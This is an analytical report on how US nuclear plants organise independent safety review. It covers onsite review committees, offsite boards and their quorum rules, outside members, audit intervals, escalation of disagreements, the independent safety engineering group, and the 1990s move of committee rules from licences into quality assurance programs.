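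The main argument for the arrangement is that the committee's attention is limited. If members have to read every correction to a valve number, they will have less time for the proposal that relies on someone running to a valve during an accident. A large bundle of minor changes also encourages them to approve it all without reading it. A single reviewer who knows the equipment and has to sign for the document may well read it more carefully than eight managers would.

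The drawback is that people from fewer disciplines see each change. The qualified reviewer decides whether someone from another discipline needs to look at it and who is competent to do so. If the reviewer does not realise that a change affects radiation protection, nobody from radiation protection will be asked to review it. For complicated changes, the reviewer need only consider consulting a colleague under AmerGen's procedure.

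AmerGen allowed the qualified reviewer and the department head to be the same person, so an author and one manager from the same department could put a routine change into use if the manager saw no need for outside review. Nine Mile Point's rules similarly allowed the reviewer to come from the author's organisation, as long as the reviewer was not the author.

On balance, the arrangement is sensible for routine changes, and probably better than asking a committee to read everything. Like the 50.59 screening, it depends on an early judgement that a change is too minor to concern anyone else. Auditors could test that judgement by showing specialists from other departments a sample of the changes that only one department had seen.

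### What insiders know, and what they share

Members of the onsite committee know the current state of the plant, including which pump has been unreliable, which jobs are behind schedule and which procedure the operators dislike. Little of this is in the safety analysis report, and an outside expert would need days to learn it.

Onsite committee members can also meet at short notice, and AmerGen's can form a quorum by telephone. Some decisions require this. AmerGen's committee reviews restarts after refuelling and forced outages, as well as what happened after a reactor trip. Constellation's offsite board need only meet once every six months, so it could not sensibly take on that work.

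A restart is also when independence is hardest to maintain, because the plant earns nothing while it is shut down and the committee members are responsible for getting it running again. AmerGen expects most members to report directly to the plant manager or the site vice president. The plant manager appoints the members, approves their qualifications and gives the committee "supervisory direction". The chair may be the director of work management, whose department plans the schedule that an unfavourable decision would disrupt.

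Members are more likely to share the same assumptions than to approve something they believe is unsafe. They may all assume, for example, that a leak is probably minor or that the repair can wait until the next outage. A member may also have a doubt that is too vague to justify delaying a colleague's work, especially if that colleague will review the member's own proposal the following week.

AmerGen's rules for technical work, attached to the same application, cover these pressures in a checklist of conditions that make mistakes more likely, including overconfidence, schedule pressure and "group think, lack of independence". The suggested remedies for group think are an independent reviewer, a panel of experts or a "devil's advocate". For schedule pressure, the suggested remedy is to confirm that the due date is real. The committee's procedure does not require any of these steps, although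 a chair could use them.

The same rules classify the possible consequences of an error in a technical document as high, medium or low. A reactor trip or a loss of more than 5 percent of output is high. The unplanned activation or loss of a safety system is medium, as is an unbudgeted cost of $100,000 or more. Managers who use this list every day may come to see lost output as more serious than the loss of a safety system, although a trip does put demands on safety equipment and a supervisor can change the classification with a colleague's agreement.

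Unlike nearly all the other members, the member from nuclear oversight is outside the plant's chain of command, because that department reports to the chief nuclear officer. But AmerGen allows this member to give up the vote to audit the committee independently. That is a reasonable choice for an auditor, but it means that nearly all the remaining voters work for the site's management.

AmerGen nevertheless regarded the committee's review as independent. In the 2007 application, it asked the NRC to remove a separate independent safety review that originated in the proceedings over restarting Three Mile Island Unit 1 after the accident at Unit 2. The company argued that the onsite committee already did the same job, since its members must not have prepared or technically reviewed the document under review. That rule stops people from approving their own work, but it does not help when all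 the members want the plant back on line quickly.

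## The offsite board: independence and outside members

The offsite board's rules reduce the influence of people under pressure to keep the plant running. They limit how many members may come from the plant and how many line managers may count towards a quorum. They generally don't require members from outside the company, although many boards have them.

Section 4.3 of ANSI N18.7 covers independent review. The NRC's 1981 manual chapter referred staff to a second industry standard, ANSI/ANS-3.1, for the reviewers' qualifications. Companies set out the details in their own rules.

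### Membership, quorum and meetings

Constellation Energy Nuclear Group has these rules for its board:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Size | At least five members, including the chairperson |
| Plant staff | No more than a minority of members may belong to the onsite operating organisation |
| Appointment | The chief nuclear officer appoints the chairperson, who appoints the other members and picks a vice chairperson from among them |
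| Quorum | A majority of the regular members, including the chairperson or vice chairperson |
| Line managers | No more than a minority of the quorum may have line responsibility for operating a company nuclear plant |
| Alternates | The company must name them in advance, and they may attend only when a regular member has a legitimate reason to be absent |
| Meetings | At least once every six months |
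| New plants | The board must be working at least a year before the first fuel goes into the reactor |
| Consultants | The board should use them for expert advice, as the chairperson decides |

The minimum meeting frequency is the same in a plant's first year of operation as in later years. There is a good case for meeting more often at first, when the procedures are untested and the staff are still learning the plant, but Constellation leaves that to the chairperson. Its rule for new plants does give the board a year to look at training and procedures before fuel is loaded.

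Constellation requires its independent reviewers to have expertise in twelve fields: plant operations, nuclear engineering, chemistry, metallurgy, nondestructive testing, radiological safety, mechanical engineering, electrical engineering, instrumentation and control, quality assurance, training, and emergency planning. Nondestructive testing means looking for cracks and thinning metal without damaging the part, for instance with ultrasound. Each member of a five-person board would have to cover more than two fields on average, but the requirement applies to the company's independent reviewers collectively, so it is not clear that the board needs its own metallurgist.

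Some boards look at proposals more closely than Constellation's, which relies largely on the onsite committee's minutes. AmerGen's onsite committees at Oyster Creek and Three Mile Island reviewed the company's 2007 request for licence changes before the offsite board approved it. Holtec International, which owns the Palisades plant in Michigan, describes a board that evaluates proposed design changes and licence amendments as well as events, repairs and the plant's safety culture.

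### Counting votes on a nine-member board

Suppose a nine-member board has four line managers, two engineers from head office and three people from outside the company. Constellation's rules do not set a voting threshold for its board, so assume a recommendation needs a simple majority of the members present.

A majority of nine is five, so five members can hold a meeting. No more than two of them may be line managers, because three would be a majority. The same calculation for larger meetings gives:

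| Members present | Most line managers allowed | Fewest other members | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

However many members attend, the other members can outvote the line managers. Without the cap, the four line managers could meet with one head-office engineer and win every vote 4–1.

The cap also helps the outside members on this board. Every valid meeting needs at least three people who are not line managers, and head office supplies only two, so at least one outsider has to be there. But that outsider could be outvoted 4–1 by the company's own staff. The three outsiders can pass a recommendation on their own only if they all attend and the meeting has just five members. If the company replaced them with three more head-office engineers, the board would still satisfy every rule in Constellation's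 list.

The wording may leave a loophole. Suppose seven members attend, four of them line managers. The meeting breaks the cap if "quorum" means everyone present. But someone could argue that the three other members and two of the line managers form a valid quorum of five, and that the cap doesn't apply to the remaining two line managers. If all seven voted, the line managers could win 4–3. A company can avoid this by applying the cap to everyone who votes.

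The membership limit applies to plant staff, while the quorum limit applies to people with line responsibility for operations. A chemist at the plant may count only toward the first limit, and a vice president who runs another of the company's plants counts only toward the second. A board that recruited managers from sister plants could therefore stay within the membership limit but struggle to form a quorum.

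### Independence from the plant, the company and the industry

A reviewer can be independent of the plant's line management, of the company, or of the nuclear industry, and each form of independence protects against a different kind of mistake.

Independence from line management is the only kind of independence that the rules consistently require, and Constellation applies it through numerical limits on membership and quorum. The main benefit is that most of the reviewers are not responsible for meeting the plant's schedule. The separation is incomplete because the chief nuclear officer, who is responsible for operating the plants, also appoints the board's chairperson and oversees its activities.

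Independence from the company depends mainly on practice. Head-office staff may have no responsibility for running the plant, but they share its budget, its procedures and often its assumptions about which problems can wait. Outsiders can compare the plant with others they know. Constellation nevertheless allows employees, outside members or both to carry out its board's review of the quality assurance program.

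Constellation requires an outsider in one area, the fire protection audit, which must use "an outside qualified fire protection consultant". A firm requirement for outside expertise was clearly possible, but the board's rules provide only that it "should" use consultants when its chairperson thinks fit.

Board members don't have to be independent of the industry, and few are. The qualification standards reasonably favour people with nuclear experience, since someone who has never worked at a plant may not know what to ask. But if the whole industry believes that a type of leak is a nuisance rather than a hazard, a retired executive from another utility probably believes it too. A board could reduce that risk by adding someone from aviation or chemical manufacturing, as long as other members could explain the plant. Without such a member, the plant depends on the NRC and other outside critics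 to question the industry's assumptions.

### Who the outside members are

Outside members are often retired nuclear executives, but companies also recruit former regulators and serving officers of other utilities. Holtec profiles three members of the Palisades board, all of whom have held senior posts at other nuclear companies.

Michael Rencheck, who chairs the board, was chief executive of the Canadian nuclear operator Bruce Power from 2016 to 2024 and its executive vice chairman until June 2026. Before that, he was deputy chief operating officer of AREVA, a French nuclear company.

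Edward Callan held maintenance, engineering and operations posts at the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania before becoming plant manager. He was later a vice president at Exelon and then Constellation, with responsibilities that included refuelling outages and nuclear oversight. He ran Three Mile Island from 2015 to 2019. From 2022 to 2025 he chaired a subcommittee of the safety review board for the Tennessee Valley Authority's nuclear plants.

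Joel Gebbie retired in 2022 as chief nuclear officer of American Electric Power. He owns a firm that advises the US nuclear industry on operations, finance and leadership, and through it he has worked on offsite review boards. He has also chaired an advisory council at the Nuclear Energy Institute.

These are useful people to have on a board. Someone who has managed outages knows how a schedule can influence a technical decision, and a former chief nuclear officer is unlikely to be intimidated by a current one. But their biographies mostly describe management careers, and none describes a specialist career in metallurgy, nondestructive testing or chemistry. A board of people like them would also need specialist members or good consultants.

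The same people also move between running plants and reviewing them. Callan supports the startup review boards at the Crane Clean Energy Center, the renamed Three Mile Island Unit 1, where he was interim vice president in 2025. He must know the plant extremely well, but he may also have to review the results of his own decisions or the work of people he hired. A board should therefore record such connections and decide when a member should step aside.

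Selection usually depends on professional reputation and personal contacts, and the company pays outside members for their time. Constellation's rules for its board don't cover fees, fixed terms, reappointment or outside business interests. The chief nuclear officer, whom the board advises, chooses the chairperson, who chooses the other members.

A consultant who wants another appointment, or other work from the company, may hesitate to tell an executive that a plant is badly run. The incentive to be tactful is weaker for a retired executive who doesn't need the money or a consultant with many clients, and a reputation for candour can attract work. Serving officers of other utilities depend less on the fee, but two companies that send reviewers to each other may both prefer polite reports.

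Fixed terms and a published fee would make it harder to drop a member for being difficult. The company's directors could also appoint the chairperson. Neither change would cost much or require the board to accept members who know less about nuclear plants.

### What happens on a visit

Boards set their own programmes, but a typical visit takes several days. Beforehand, members read the onsite committee's minutes, audit reports, event investigations and trend data. They then divide into subcommittees for areas such as operations, engineering and maintenance. The subcommittee Callan chaired at the Tennessee Valley Authority covered maintenance and work management.

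At the plant, the subcommittees interview managers and should also talk to supervisors and technicians, preferably without their bosses in the room. They watch work in progress, sit in on planning meetings and walk through the plant. Constellation's definition of a review, "a deliberately critical examination", includes observation of plant operation.

Suppose the onsite committee's minutes list three seal failures on the same cooling pump in eighteen months. Each time, maintenance replaced the seal and closed the entry in the corrective action program. A board member from another company asks why the seals last six months when similar ones elsewhere last for years. In the pump room, the member notices a strong vibration, and a technician says the plant has twice postponed replacing the pump. People at the plant already had all this information, but nobody had put it together.

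Toward the end of the visit, the subcommittees compare notes, and the board agrees on its main concerns before holding a closing meeting with the site's managers and senior executives. In this example, a useful meeting would cover the postponed pump work and the habit of treating repeat failures separately, since that habit may affect other equipment. Constellation's board must record its decisions and recommendations in minutes and promptly send them to the managers responsible for the areas reviewed. The minutes should also identify every document the board reviewed.

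The full board's oversight depends heavily on its subcommittees, because it may hear only about the problems they choose to raise. Constellation requires subcommittees to report their results to the board, but it does not expressly apply the board's limits on plant staff and line managers to them, and not all of their members have to belong to the board. A chairperson who cares about independence would apply similar limits to the subcommittees anyway.

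The other weakness is how little time the board spends at the plant. A board that makes two three-day visits a year sees the plant on six days, and the staff know when it is coming. Constellation expects its reviewers to be "cognizant of day-to-day activities", which is hard on that schedule. Reading the minutes between visits helps, as does phoning someone who will answer frankly.

### Overseeing the audits

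The board must oversee audits, which gives it information from the months when it isn't at the plant. At Constellation, a quality and performance assessment department does most of the auditing. The board must ensure that the required audits take place and must monitor their results.

The board must also review the quality assurance program every two years, through an audit or the equivalent of one. Its members have to establish whether the program is "meaningful" as well as whether it complies with Appendix B, so they cannot just check that the paperwork exists.

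The required frequency of ordinary audits varies between documents. The NRC's 1978 guide has shorter intervals than Constellation's program for several important subjects:

| Subject of audit | NRC guide, at least every | Constellation, at least every |
|---|---|---|
| Whether corrections of safety-related deficiencies have worked | 6 months | 2 years |
| Compliance with technical specifications and licence conditions | 12 months | 2 years |
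| Staff performance, training and qualifications | 12 months | 2 years |
| All safety-related functions | 2 years | 2 years |

The first row shows the largest difference. A plant following the guide would audit its corrections at least four times for every audit Constellation requires. Constellation can audit more often, based on performance and the importance of the work. But someone has to recognise poor performance before it can lead to more audits, and an ineffective repair may be what an audit would have found.

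Constellation also allows a 90-day grace period for most of these audits. If an audit is due on 15 June and takes place on 13 August, the next is still due on 15 June two years later, so delays don't accumulate. Audits whose timing is set by regulation, such as emergency preparedness and security audits, get no grace period.

Auditors must not be directly responsible for the work they audit. The NRC's 2015 criteria for new licence applications also require lead auditors to pass an examination. They must normally have taken part in at least five quality assurance audits in the previous three years, including a nuclear audit in the last year.

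The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Quality Assurance Program Description*, a template that companies can adapt, requires managers to respond to every audit finding. The company must then check any corrections through inspections, repeat audits or other suitable means. A board overseeing this process should ask how many findings are overdue and how many have recurred after a manager declared them fixed. Five separate findings about late repairs may each look minor to the department that receives them, but the board can see that they have a common cause.

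Every two years, an independent organisation evaluates Constellation's internal monitoring and assessment and reports to senior management. The company gives the Nuclear Industry Evaluation Program as an example of a suitable organisation. Its evaluators would come from outside the company but from within the nuclear industry.

### Using a department or individual reviewers instead

The standard lets a company assign independent review to an organisational unit, such as a head-office safety department, or to individual reviewers instead of a standing board. Constellation's definition of independent review covers both alternatives.

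Three Mile Island Unit 1 used this alternative after the 1979 accident at Unit 2. According to AmerGen, the reviews had previously been done by a committee in the corporate technical support staff of Metropolitan Edison, the plant's former operator. In April 1982 the NRC approved new technical specifications that assigned the reviews to an individual or group without direct responsibility for the activity under review. It approved similar rules for Oyster Creek in January 1984. The purpose was to make people more accountable for the reviews.

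That was a reasonable aim, because a named reviewer who signs a document cannot later blame a committee, and a full-time department can examine a proposal when it arrives instead of waiting for a meeting, and can follow a problem for months. The main disadvantage is that a single reviewer has nobody from another discipline to raise an objection. A department of employees is also less protected from company pressure than a board with outsiders, and the limits on a board's membership and quorum have no obvious equivalent for one person.

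An independent safety engineering group supplements the offsite board and has some of the same strengths as a review department. Under the NRC's manual chapter, its engineers need a degree and two to four years' experience in their field, including one or two in nuclear work, and the group must report to management at least monthly. Its members are therefore likely to be much less senior than the board's, but they are at the plant every working day. They can collect evidence that a board member who is a former chief nuclear officer can put bluntly to the current one.

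In 2007, AmerGen asked the NRC to drop the separate reviews at Three Mile Island and Oyster Creek, citing the work of both the onsite committees and the offsite board. NEI's *Streamlined Use of Off-Site Review Committee* would also remove the formal licensing requirement for the offsite board.

AmerGen acknowledged that the onsite committees did not review written summaries of audit reports, which the separate reviews had covered. The company's proposal would drop the requirement for separate review of those summaries without sending them to the onsite committees. The offsite board would then be the main review body able to spot a problem that recurred across audits.

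## How advice reaches senior management and what happens when it is refused

An offsite board that finds the same weakness in several audits can recommend a fix, but it usually cannot order one. Whether the plant makes the fix depends on who receives the recommendation, how soon they receive it, and what they have to do before rejecting it.

### Who reports to whom

The onsite committee advises the plant manager, who directly supervises many of its members. Under an older version (revision 7) of Constellation Energy Nuclear Group's quality assurance program, the plant general manager is also responsible for referring matters to higher management and independent reviewers in good time. The committee can also reach senior people through copies of its minutes and through a special notice when it disagrees with the manager. Without these channels, a manager who wanted to conceal a problem would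 be well placed to do so.

The offsite board advises a company executive. In the NRC's 1981 template for Westinghouse plants, that executive is the vice president for operations. At Constellation it is the chief nuclear officer, who was also the chief operations officer. The head of Constellation's quality and performance assessment department, which does most of the auditing, reported to the same executive.

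Line managers, auditors and the offsite board therefore all took their concerns to one person. This is useful because an executive who accepts the board's advice can order every plant to follow it. But the executive may be the one making the mistake, and the board's rules give it no formal route to the chief executive or the company's directors. A well-connected chairperson could phone the chief executive anyway, though not every chairperson would.

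Some operators outside the United States have oversight committees that report directly to the board of directors. Nawah Energy Company's *Oversight Committees* describes one at the company, which runs the Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates. The committee has six members with long international experience of nuclear energy, and it is separate from the company's nuclear safety review board. It meets at least four times a year, and its members periodically inspect facilities and talk to staff. *Independent Oversight*, a guideline from the World Association of Nuclear Operators, similarly calls for independent assessments to reach senior leaders, for example up to the board of directors.

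Few directors could judge a dispute about pump seals on their own. If only the chief nuclear officer briefs them, they hear one side of it.

### Minutes, deadlines and inspectors

Most advice travels in writing. The NRC's template and Constellation's program have different rules on who gets each document and when:

| Document | NRC template, 1981 | Constellation program |
|---|---|---|
| Onsite committee's minutes | Superintendent of power plants and offsite board, no deadline | Plant general manager, site vice president and the board's chairperson, no deadline |
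| Notice that the committee and the plant manager disagree | Superintendent of power plants and offsite board, within 24 hours | Site vice president and the board's chairperson, within 24 hours |
| Committee's report on a violation of the technical specifications | Superintendent of power plants and offsite board, no deadline | Plant general manager, site vice president, chief nuclear officer and the board's chairperson, no deadline |
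| Offsite board's minutes | Vice president for operations, within 14 days of the meeting | Managers responsible for the areas reviewed, "promptly" |
| Offsite board's review reports | Vice president for operations, within 14 days of finishing the review | No separate rule |
| Audit reports | Vice president for operations and managers of the audited areas, within 30 days of finishing the audit | Auditors' own managers and managers of the audited areas, no fixed number of days |

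In the template, the superintendent of power plants ranks above the plant superintendent, who heads the individual plant.

Fourteen days is reasonable for a board that meets twice a year. Constellation's "promptly" might mean sooner or much later, so an auditor would struggle to prove a violation. The missing deadline for the onsite committee's minutes matters more, because that committee discusses work the plant is about to do. If the minutes take three weeks to arrive, the board's chairperson may learn about a member's doubts long after the job is finished.

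Constellation keeps records of both bodies' meetings for the life of the plant, but it keeps logs of the reactor's power level and the event reports it sends to the NRC for only five years. Someone investigating a failure could read what a committee had heard about the equipment 20 years earlier, even if the plant had thrown away that day's operating log. The onsite committee must also assign and track its open items, so the record should show whether anyone answered its questions.

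10 CFR 50.70 requires a licensee to let NRC inspectors examine its records, and the NRC stations resident inspectors at operating plants. An inspector can ask for the committee's minutes and compare them with what the plant did, for example to check that the committee reviewed a procedure before operators used it. But the template does not require the licensee to send minutes to the NRC, so an inspector has to choose which ones to read.

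Committee members who expect an inspector to read the minutes may phrase their doubts more mildly or raise them outside the meeting instead. Giving inspectors access is still worthwhile, because without it the NRC would have to take the company's word that the committee was doing its job.

### When the plant manager overrules the committee

Under the NRC's template, the plant superintendent is responsible for the unit's overall operation. If the onsite committee and the superintendent disagree, the committee must notify the superintendent of power plants and the offsite board in writing within 24 hours, but the plant superintendent remains responsible for resolving the disagreement. Constellation has the same rule, except that the notice goes to the site vice president and the offsite board's chairperson.

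The rule does not create a waiting period. Suppose a proposed test would disable one of a plant's two backup pumps for six hours. At 4 p.m. on Friday, the committee recommends against the test because the other pump has been unreliable. The plant manager disagrees and orders the test to start at 6 p.m. The committee can send its notice as late as 4 p.m. on Saturday, 16 hours after the test ends.

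The notice is more useful when the decision has lasting effects. If the manager had approved a new type of pump instead, the site vice president, as the manager's superior, would have had the time and authority to reverse the decision. A vice president who read the notice and did nothing could not later claim to have been unaware of the dispute. The offsite board would also have something specific to ask about on its next visit.

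The technical specifications require the committee to report disagreements with the plant manager to the manager's superior, even when the manager is more cautious than the committee. This gives the manager a reason to listen to the committee, or at least to prepare a good explanation. Going over a boss's head is normally a hostile act, but because the report is required, members do not have to decide whether a dispute is serious enough to risk the relationship.

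The rule has some obvious weaknesses. In the template, the plant superintendent chairs the committee, so the committee would have to declare a disagreement with its own chairman, who leads the discussion and supervises the other members' work.

One worried member cannot trigger the notice, which requires a disagreement between the manager and the committee as a whole. A manager who senses opposition can also rework the proposal or persuade members before they make a recommendation. Either might be good engineering or simple pressure, and someone reading brief minutes could not tell which. A plant may therefore go ten years without a disagreement notice because its committee is excellent or because it is timid.

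Neither the template nor Constellation's rules for its offsite board require a similar notice when an executive rejects the board's advice. The omission is strange because the board's recommendations may affect several plants and nobody else in the process is as independent. The company could easily fix it by sending the rejected advice and the executive's reasons to the chief executive and the directors.

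In the United Kingdom, licence condition 13 requires each nuclear site operator to have a nuclear safety committee with at least seven members, including someone independent of the operator's business. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives the full text in its *Technical Inspection Guide*, reissued in March 2026. The operator must send ONR a full record of each meeting, including any advice, within 14 days. If it intends to reject any of the advice, even in part, it must notify ONR "as soon as practicable" and give its reasons. ONR may therefore hear before the operator acts, although the condition sets no waiting period. ONR defines advice narrowly, as something that could seriously affect nuclear safety or lead to a breach of licence conditions if the operator ignored it. The operator can reject the committee's other suggestions without telling ONR. This spares ONR many trivial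 disputes, but it gives the operator a reason to classify an awkward recommendation as a suggestion.

### The full-time engineering group

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, NRC staff wanted a full-time, dedicated safety engineering staff at the plant site and a systematic review of operating experience, according to NRC's *Task I.B*, a history of this part of the agency's response. The requirement for an independent safety engineering group (ISEG) became item I.B.1.2 of NUREG-0737, the NRC's list of post-accident requirements.

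The group's five or more engineers make their recommendations to a senior technical official outside the management chain for power production. Under the NRC's template, they study NRC notices, industry advisories and event reports, including those from plants of similar design, and recommend changes to procedures, equipment, maintenance and operations. They also watch work at the plant to verify that staff do it correctly. The plant's retraining program must cover relevant industry experience the group identifies.

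In February 1980, Commissioner Richard Kennedy asked how the proposed group would relate to the existing review bodies and whether it had to be on site. Denton (1980) replied for the NRC staff in *Independent Safety Engineering Group (ISEG)* that the engineers would need daily contact with operators and continued access to the plant and its records. INPO and other industry groups could identify general problems, but somebody still had to work out what each problem meant for a particular plant.

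Kennedy had a point about duplication, because the onsite committee or the offsite board already had 18 of the 21 duties in the staff's comparison. The three new ones were assessing the performance of plant staff, evaluating the effectiveness of the quality assurance program, and evaluating the operating experience of the plant and similar units. The main difference was how much time the group would have. Five engineers who each work 220 days a year provide 1,100 person-days. A five-member board that makes two three-day visits a year provides 30, plus any time its members spend reading at home.

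With that much time, an engineer can watch a repair, come back when it fails, and look up how another plant dealt with the same part. A board member would more likely see a one-line summary of each failure. But an engineer with two years' experience may not recognise a bad management decision, or may not want to tell a vice president about it. The engineers may also get used to the plant's problems, like anyone else who works there.

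Companies with several plants could do part of the work centrally and keep a slightly smaller group at each site. The staff thought people away from the plant could check other review groups' minutes and make sure that someone carried out the groups' recommendations. Most of the other duties needed people on site.

The reporting line is better protected than the offsite board's because the official who receives the recommendations is not responsible for producing power. But this official may have no authority over the plant and might have to persuade the same vice president for operations who receives the board's advice.

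The early technical specifications also did not require the group to keep records. An NRC regional office noticed the omission at San Onofre Unit 2 in California in 1982. Thompson (1982), in *Technical Specifications Regarding Safety Engineering Group*, agreed that inspectors needed records to check that the group was doing its job, and proposed that the group send its records to the corporate official every month. The NRC's review manual already called for a monthly summary to management, but as guidance for staff reviewing applications. The proposal would put the duty in the technical specifications of newly licensed plants. Thompson conceded that the change would bring no quantifiable reduction in risk.

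The NRC staff had planned to try the group at newly licensed plants before requiring it more widely. They also considered a broader program to improve organisation and management at all 142 plants then operating or under construction. According to the NRC, analysts assumed that the program would reduce human error by 20 percent at the worst-managed quarter of plants, by 10 percent at the middle half, and not at all at the best-managed quarter. They estimated that it would cost industry and the NRC about $66 million. The staff gave the program medium priority but closed it in 1987 without new requirements, citing industry initiatives and the Commission's move away from prescriptive rules.

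The group never existed at every US plant. Constellation's program refers readers to each unit's safety analysis report for any commitment to have one, which is a less prominent place than the technical specifications.

### Advice or a power to stop

British and American regulators have both wanted to keep reviewers out of the decision. ONR does not want an operator to require its nuclear safety committee to "agree, endorse or approve" anything, because this could undermine the committee's advisory role. The committee may still advise the operator to reject a safety submission as inadequate. Denton similarly did not want the ISEG to sign off on work, because signing would draw it into the operating organisation.

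There is a serious argument against giving the committee a veto. If a plant manager needs the committee's consent, each can blame the other after an accident. Reviewers who have approved a modification also have their own decision to defend when it starts causing trouble. A veto does not always make a plant safer, either. A committee that blocks a repair because the paperwork is incomplete may leave a damaged part in service, and an outside member who visits twice a year may not know how badly the plant needs the repair.

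The argument for a power to stop starts with the plant manager's incentives. A manager who will be held accountable after an accident still faces schedule pressure beforehand, and may honestly believe the risk is small. In the pump example, everyone followed the disagreement rule, and the test still went ahead before anyone more senior heard about it.

Plants already limit line management's authority in other ways, and plant managers still remain responsible for their plants. At Constellation, the quality and performance assessment department can stop work, and its head can suspend unsatisfactory work and hold back defective materials. If its staff disagree with another department, the dispute goes to the site managers on each side, then to the fleet quality manager and the site vice president, then to the chief nuclear officer, and finally to the chief executive. Under the NRC's template,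 a plant that violates a safety limit must phone the NRC within an hour and may not restart the reactor until the Commission authorises it.

However, those powers are mostly used to enforce existing requirements, such as when a weld fails inspection or a reading exceeds a limit. A review committee's objection is more often a judgement about an uncertain risk, such as whether an unreliable pump will run for another six hours. A power to stop work because of such a judgement is much broader, and a company would need a quick way to settle disputes over it.

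The distinction between advice and approval can also be unclear in practice. In a 2007 letter to the NRC, AmerGen said that its onsite committees had "reviewed" the proposed licence changes and its offsite board had "approved" them. If the company would not have sent the request without that approval, the offsite board had something close to a veto, whatever its formal role.

A temporary hold would be a sensible compromise for actions that finish quickly or are hard to reverse. If the committee objected, the plant would wait for the site vice president's written decision, unless waiting was dangerous. Line management would keep the final decision, but a manager under less schedule pressure would make it before the work started. The 24-hour notice is enough for an ordinary procedure change, which a superior can reverse later.

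A hold would cause some delay, and a vice president who also wanted the plant running might approve nearly everything. The hold also wouldn't help when the committee shares the plant manager's mistaken view, because there would be no disagreement to refer to the vice president.

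## Moving the rules from the licence to the quality assurance program

Until the 1990s, the rules for a plant's review committees were usually part of its operating licence. Between 1993 and 1999 the NRC let licensees move these rules into the quality assurance program, and then made that program easier to change. The move made later changes to a committee's membership or review duties quicker and less public, though it did not itself change either.

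### Why committee rules no longer fitted the licence

In July 1993 the Commission published a policy statement on which requirements belonged in technical specifications. AmerGen, which relied on the statement in its 2007 request to the NRC, summarised its four criteria. An operating limit should stay in the technical specifications if it concerned any of these:

- instruments that warn control room operators of serious deterioration in the vessel and pipes that hold the reactor's cooling water;
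- a condition, design feature or restriction that an accident analysis takes as its starting point;
- equipment that the plant mainly relies on to limit an accident;
- equipment that experience or risk calculations have shown to be important to public safety.

Limits that met none of the criteria could move to the safety analysis report, where the licensee could change them under 10 CFR 50.59. The Commission added the criteria to 10 CFR 50.36 in July 1995.

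The Commission wrote the four criteria for equipment, and a committee meets none of them. The regulation still lists review and audit among the administrative controls that technical specifications must cover. But according to AmerGen, the NRC decided that it could apply the same reasoning to administrative controls. Under that approach, a rule could come out of the technical specifications if 50.36 did not specifically require it and the plant did not need it to prevent an event "giving rise to an immediate threat to the public health and safety".

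The immediate-threat test is reasonable for equipment such as a pump but works poorly for a committee, because the slow decline that an offsite board is meant to notice is by definition not an immediate threat. Almost any rule about review would fail the test, however useful the review was.

The NRC's new template specifications followed the same approach. AmerGen pointed out that the versions for Babcock and Wilcox plants and General Electric plants no longer contained the detailed review and audit sections found in its own licences. Plants that kept their older specifications had to apply for an amendment to remove those sections.

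### What the 1995 letter allowed

The NRC explained how to do this in Administrative Letter 95-06, which it sent to every holder of a reactor operating licence or construction permit on 12 December 1995. Licensees were already asking for such amendments because every reorganisation made some of the detail outdated. The letter described what the staff had been accepting. It imposed no new requirements and did not ask for a reply, so each company could decide whether to apply.

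The letter covered these groups of rules:

| Rules that could move | What the quality assurance program should then contain |
|---|---|
| Independent safety engineering group | A commitment to the group's functions, about as detailed as the old text |
| Review and audit | The old text intact, or a description of the review bodies plus a reference to standards, such as ANSI N18.7, that explicitly duplicate the old rules |
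| Review of procedures | A commitment to follow an accepted standard such as N18.7, plus any site-specific rules that the standard lacks |
| Records | The old text, or a reference to an accepted standard that explicitly duplicates it |

The staff advised licensees several times to move the text intact, because this made the application simpler to review. If a company instead replaced two pages of committee rules with a reference to N18.7, someone at the NRC had to compare the two documents line by line. Copying the text also made it harder to lose a requirement.

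The letter allowed licensees to relax their audit schedules during the move. They could replace fixed intervals with a schedule based on how well each part of the plant was performing, as long as no interval exceeded two years. Audits of corrective work could therefore go from every six months to every two years.

Intervals set by regulation, such as those for emergency and security plans, did not change, and outside consultants still audited fire protection every three years.

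### Two ways to change the same rule

Suppose a company wants to alter its offsite board's quorum. The procedure depends on which document contains the rule.

| Step | Rule in the technical specifications | Rule in the quality assurance program |
|---|---|---|
| When the company needs NRC approval | For any change | Only for a reduction in commitment |
| Who first decides whether approval is needed | Nobody, because it always is | The company |
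| Notice to the public | Published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal | None required |
| Public comment | 30 days | None required |
| Chance to request a hearing | 60 days | None |
| Notice to the state | The company sends a copy to a state official | None required |
| How the NRC learns of a change that needs no approval | Does not arise | Through the company's periodic updates |

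An NRC notice in the Federal Register (2009) describes the licence procedure. The NRC first makes a proposed finding on whether the amendment involves a "significant hazards consideration". It does not if the answer to each of three questions is no:

1. Would the amendment significantly increase the probability or consequences of an accident already evaluated?
2. Would it create the possibility of a new or different kind of accident?
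3. Would it significantly reduce a margin of safety?

Anyone whose interests the amendment might affect can ask for a hearing. The request has to explain how the amendment would affect them and raise at least one specific objection, with enough information to show a genuine dispute with the company. If the NRC's final answer to all three questions is no, it can issue the amendment before holding the hearing.

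A change to a committee's quorum would nearly always pass this test, since no accident calculation uses the quorum as an input. An opponent could therefore be granted a hearing and still see the new rule take effect before the hearing began. The notices are also easy to miss. The March 2009 notice covers two weeks of applications from around the country, including three for Three Mile Island Unit 1, on control rods, radioactivity in the coolant, and steam generators.

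So the public lost less than one might think from the table, but it still lost something. Under the licence procedure, a former employee or local campaigner who read the notices would learn that a company wanted to weaken its safety review, and would have a month to object. Under 50.54(a), that person might find out only by comparing two versions of a long quality assurance document, if they knew there was a new one.

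### The dispute over "reduction in commitment"

The NRC adopted the 50.54(a) test in January 1983 because some licensees had changed their quality assurance programs without telling the agency, and some of those programs were no longer acceptable. For the next twelve years, companies and NRC staff argued about what counted as a reduction.

In June 1995, six months before the administrative letter, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's association, petitioned the NRC to replace the test. It complained that NRC staff sometimes treated almost any change as a reduction, whatever its importance to safety. Its examples included changes in who approved a procedure, a reorganisation of the company, and less frequent audits with little effect on safety. The NEI was asking for more freedom to change the quality assurance program while licensees were moving their committee rules into it.

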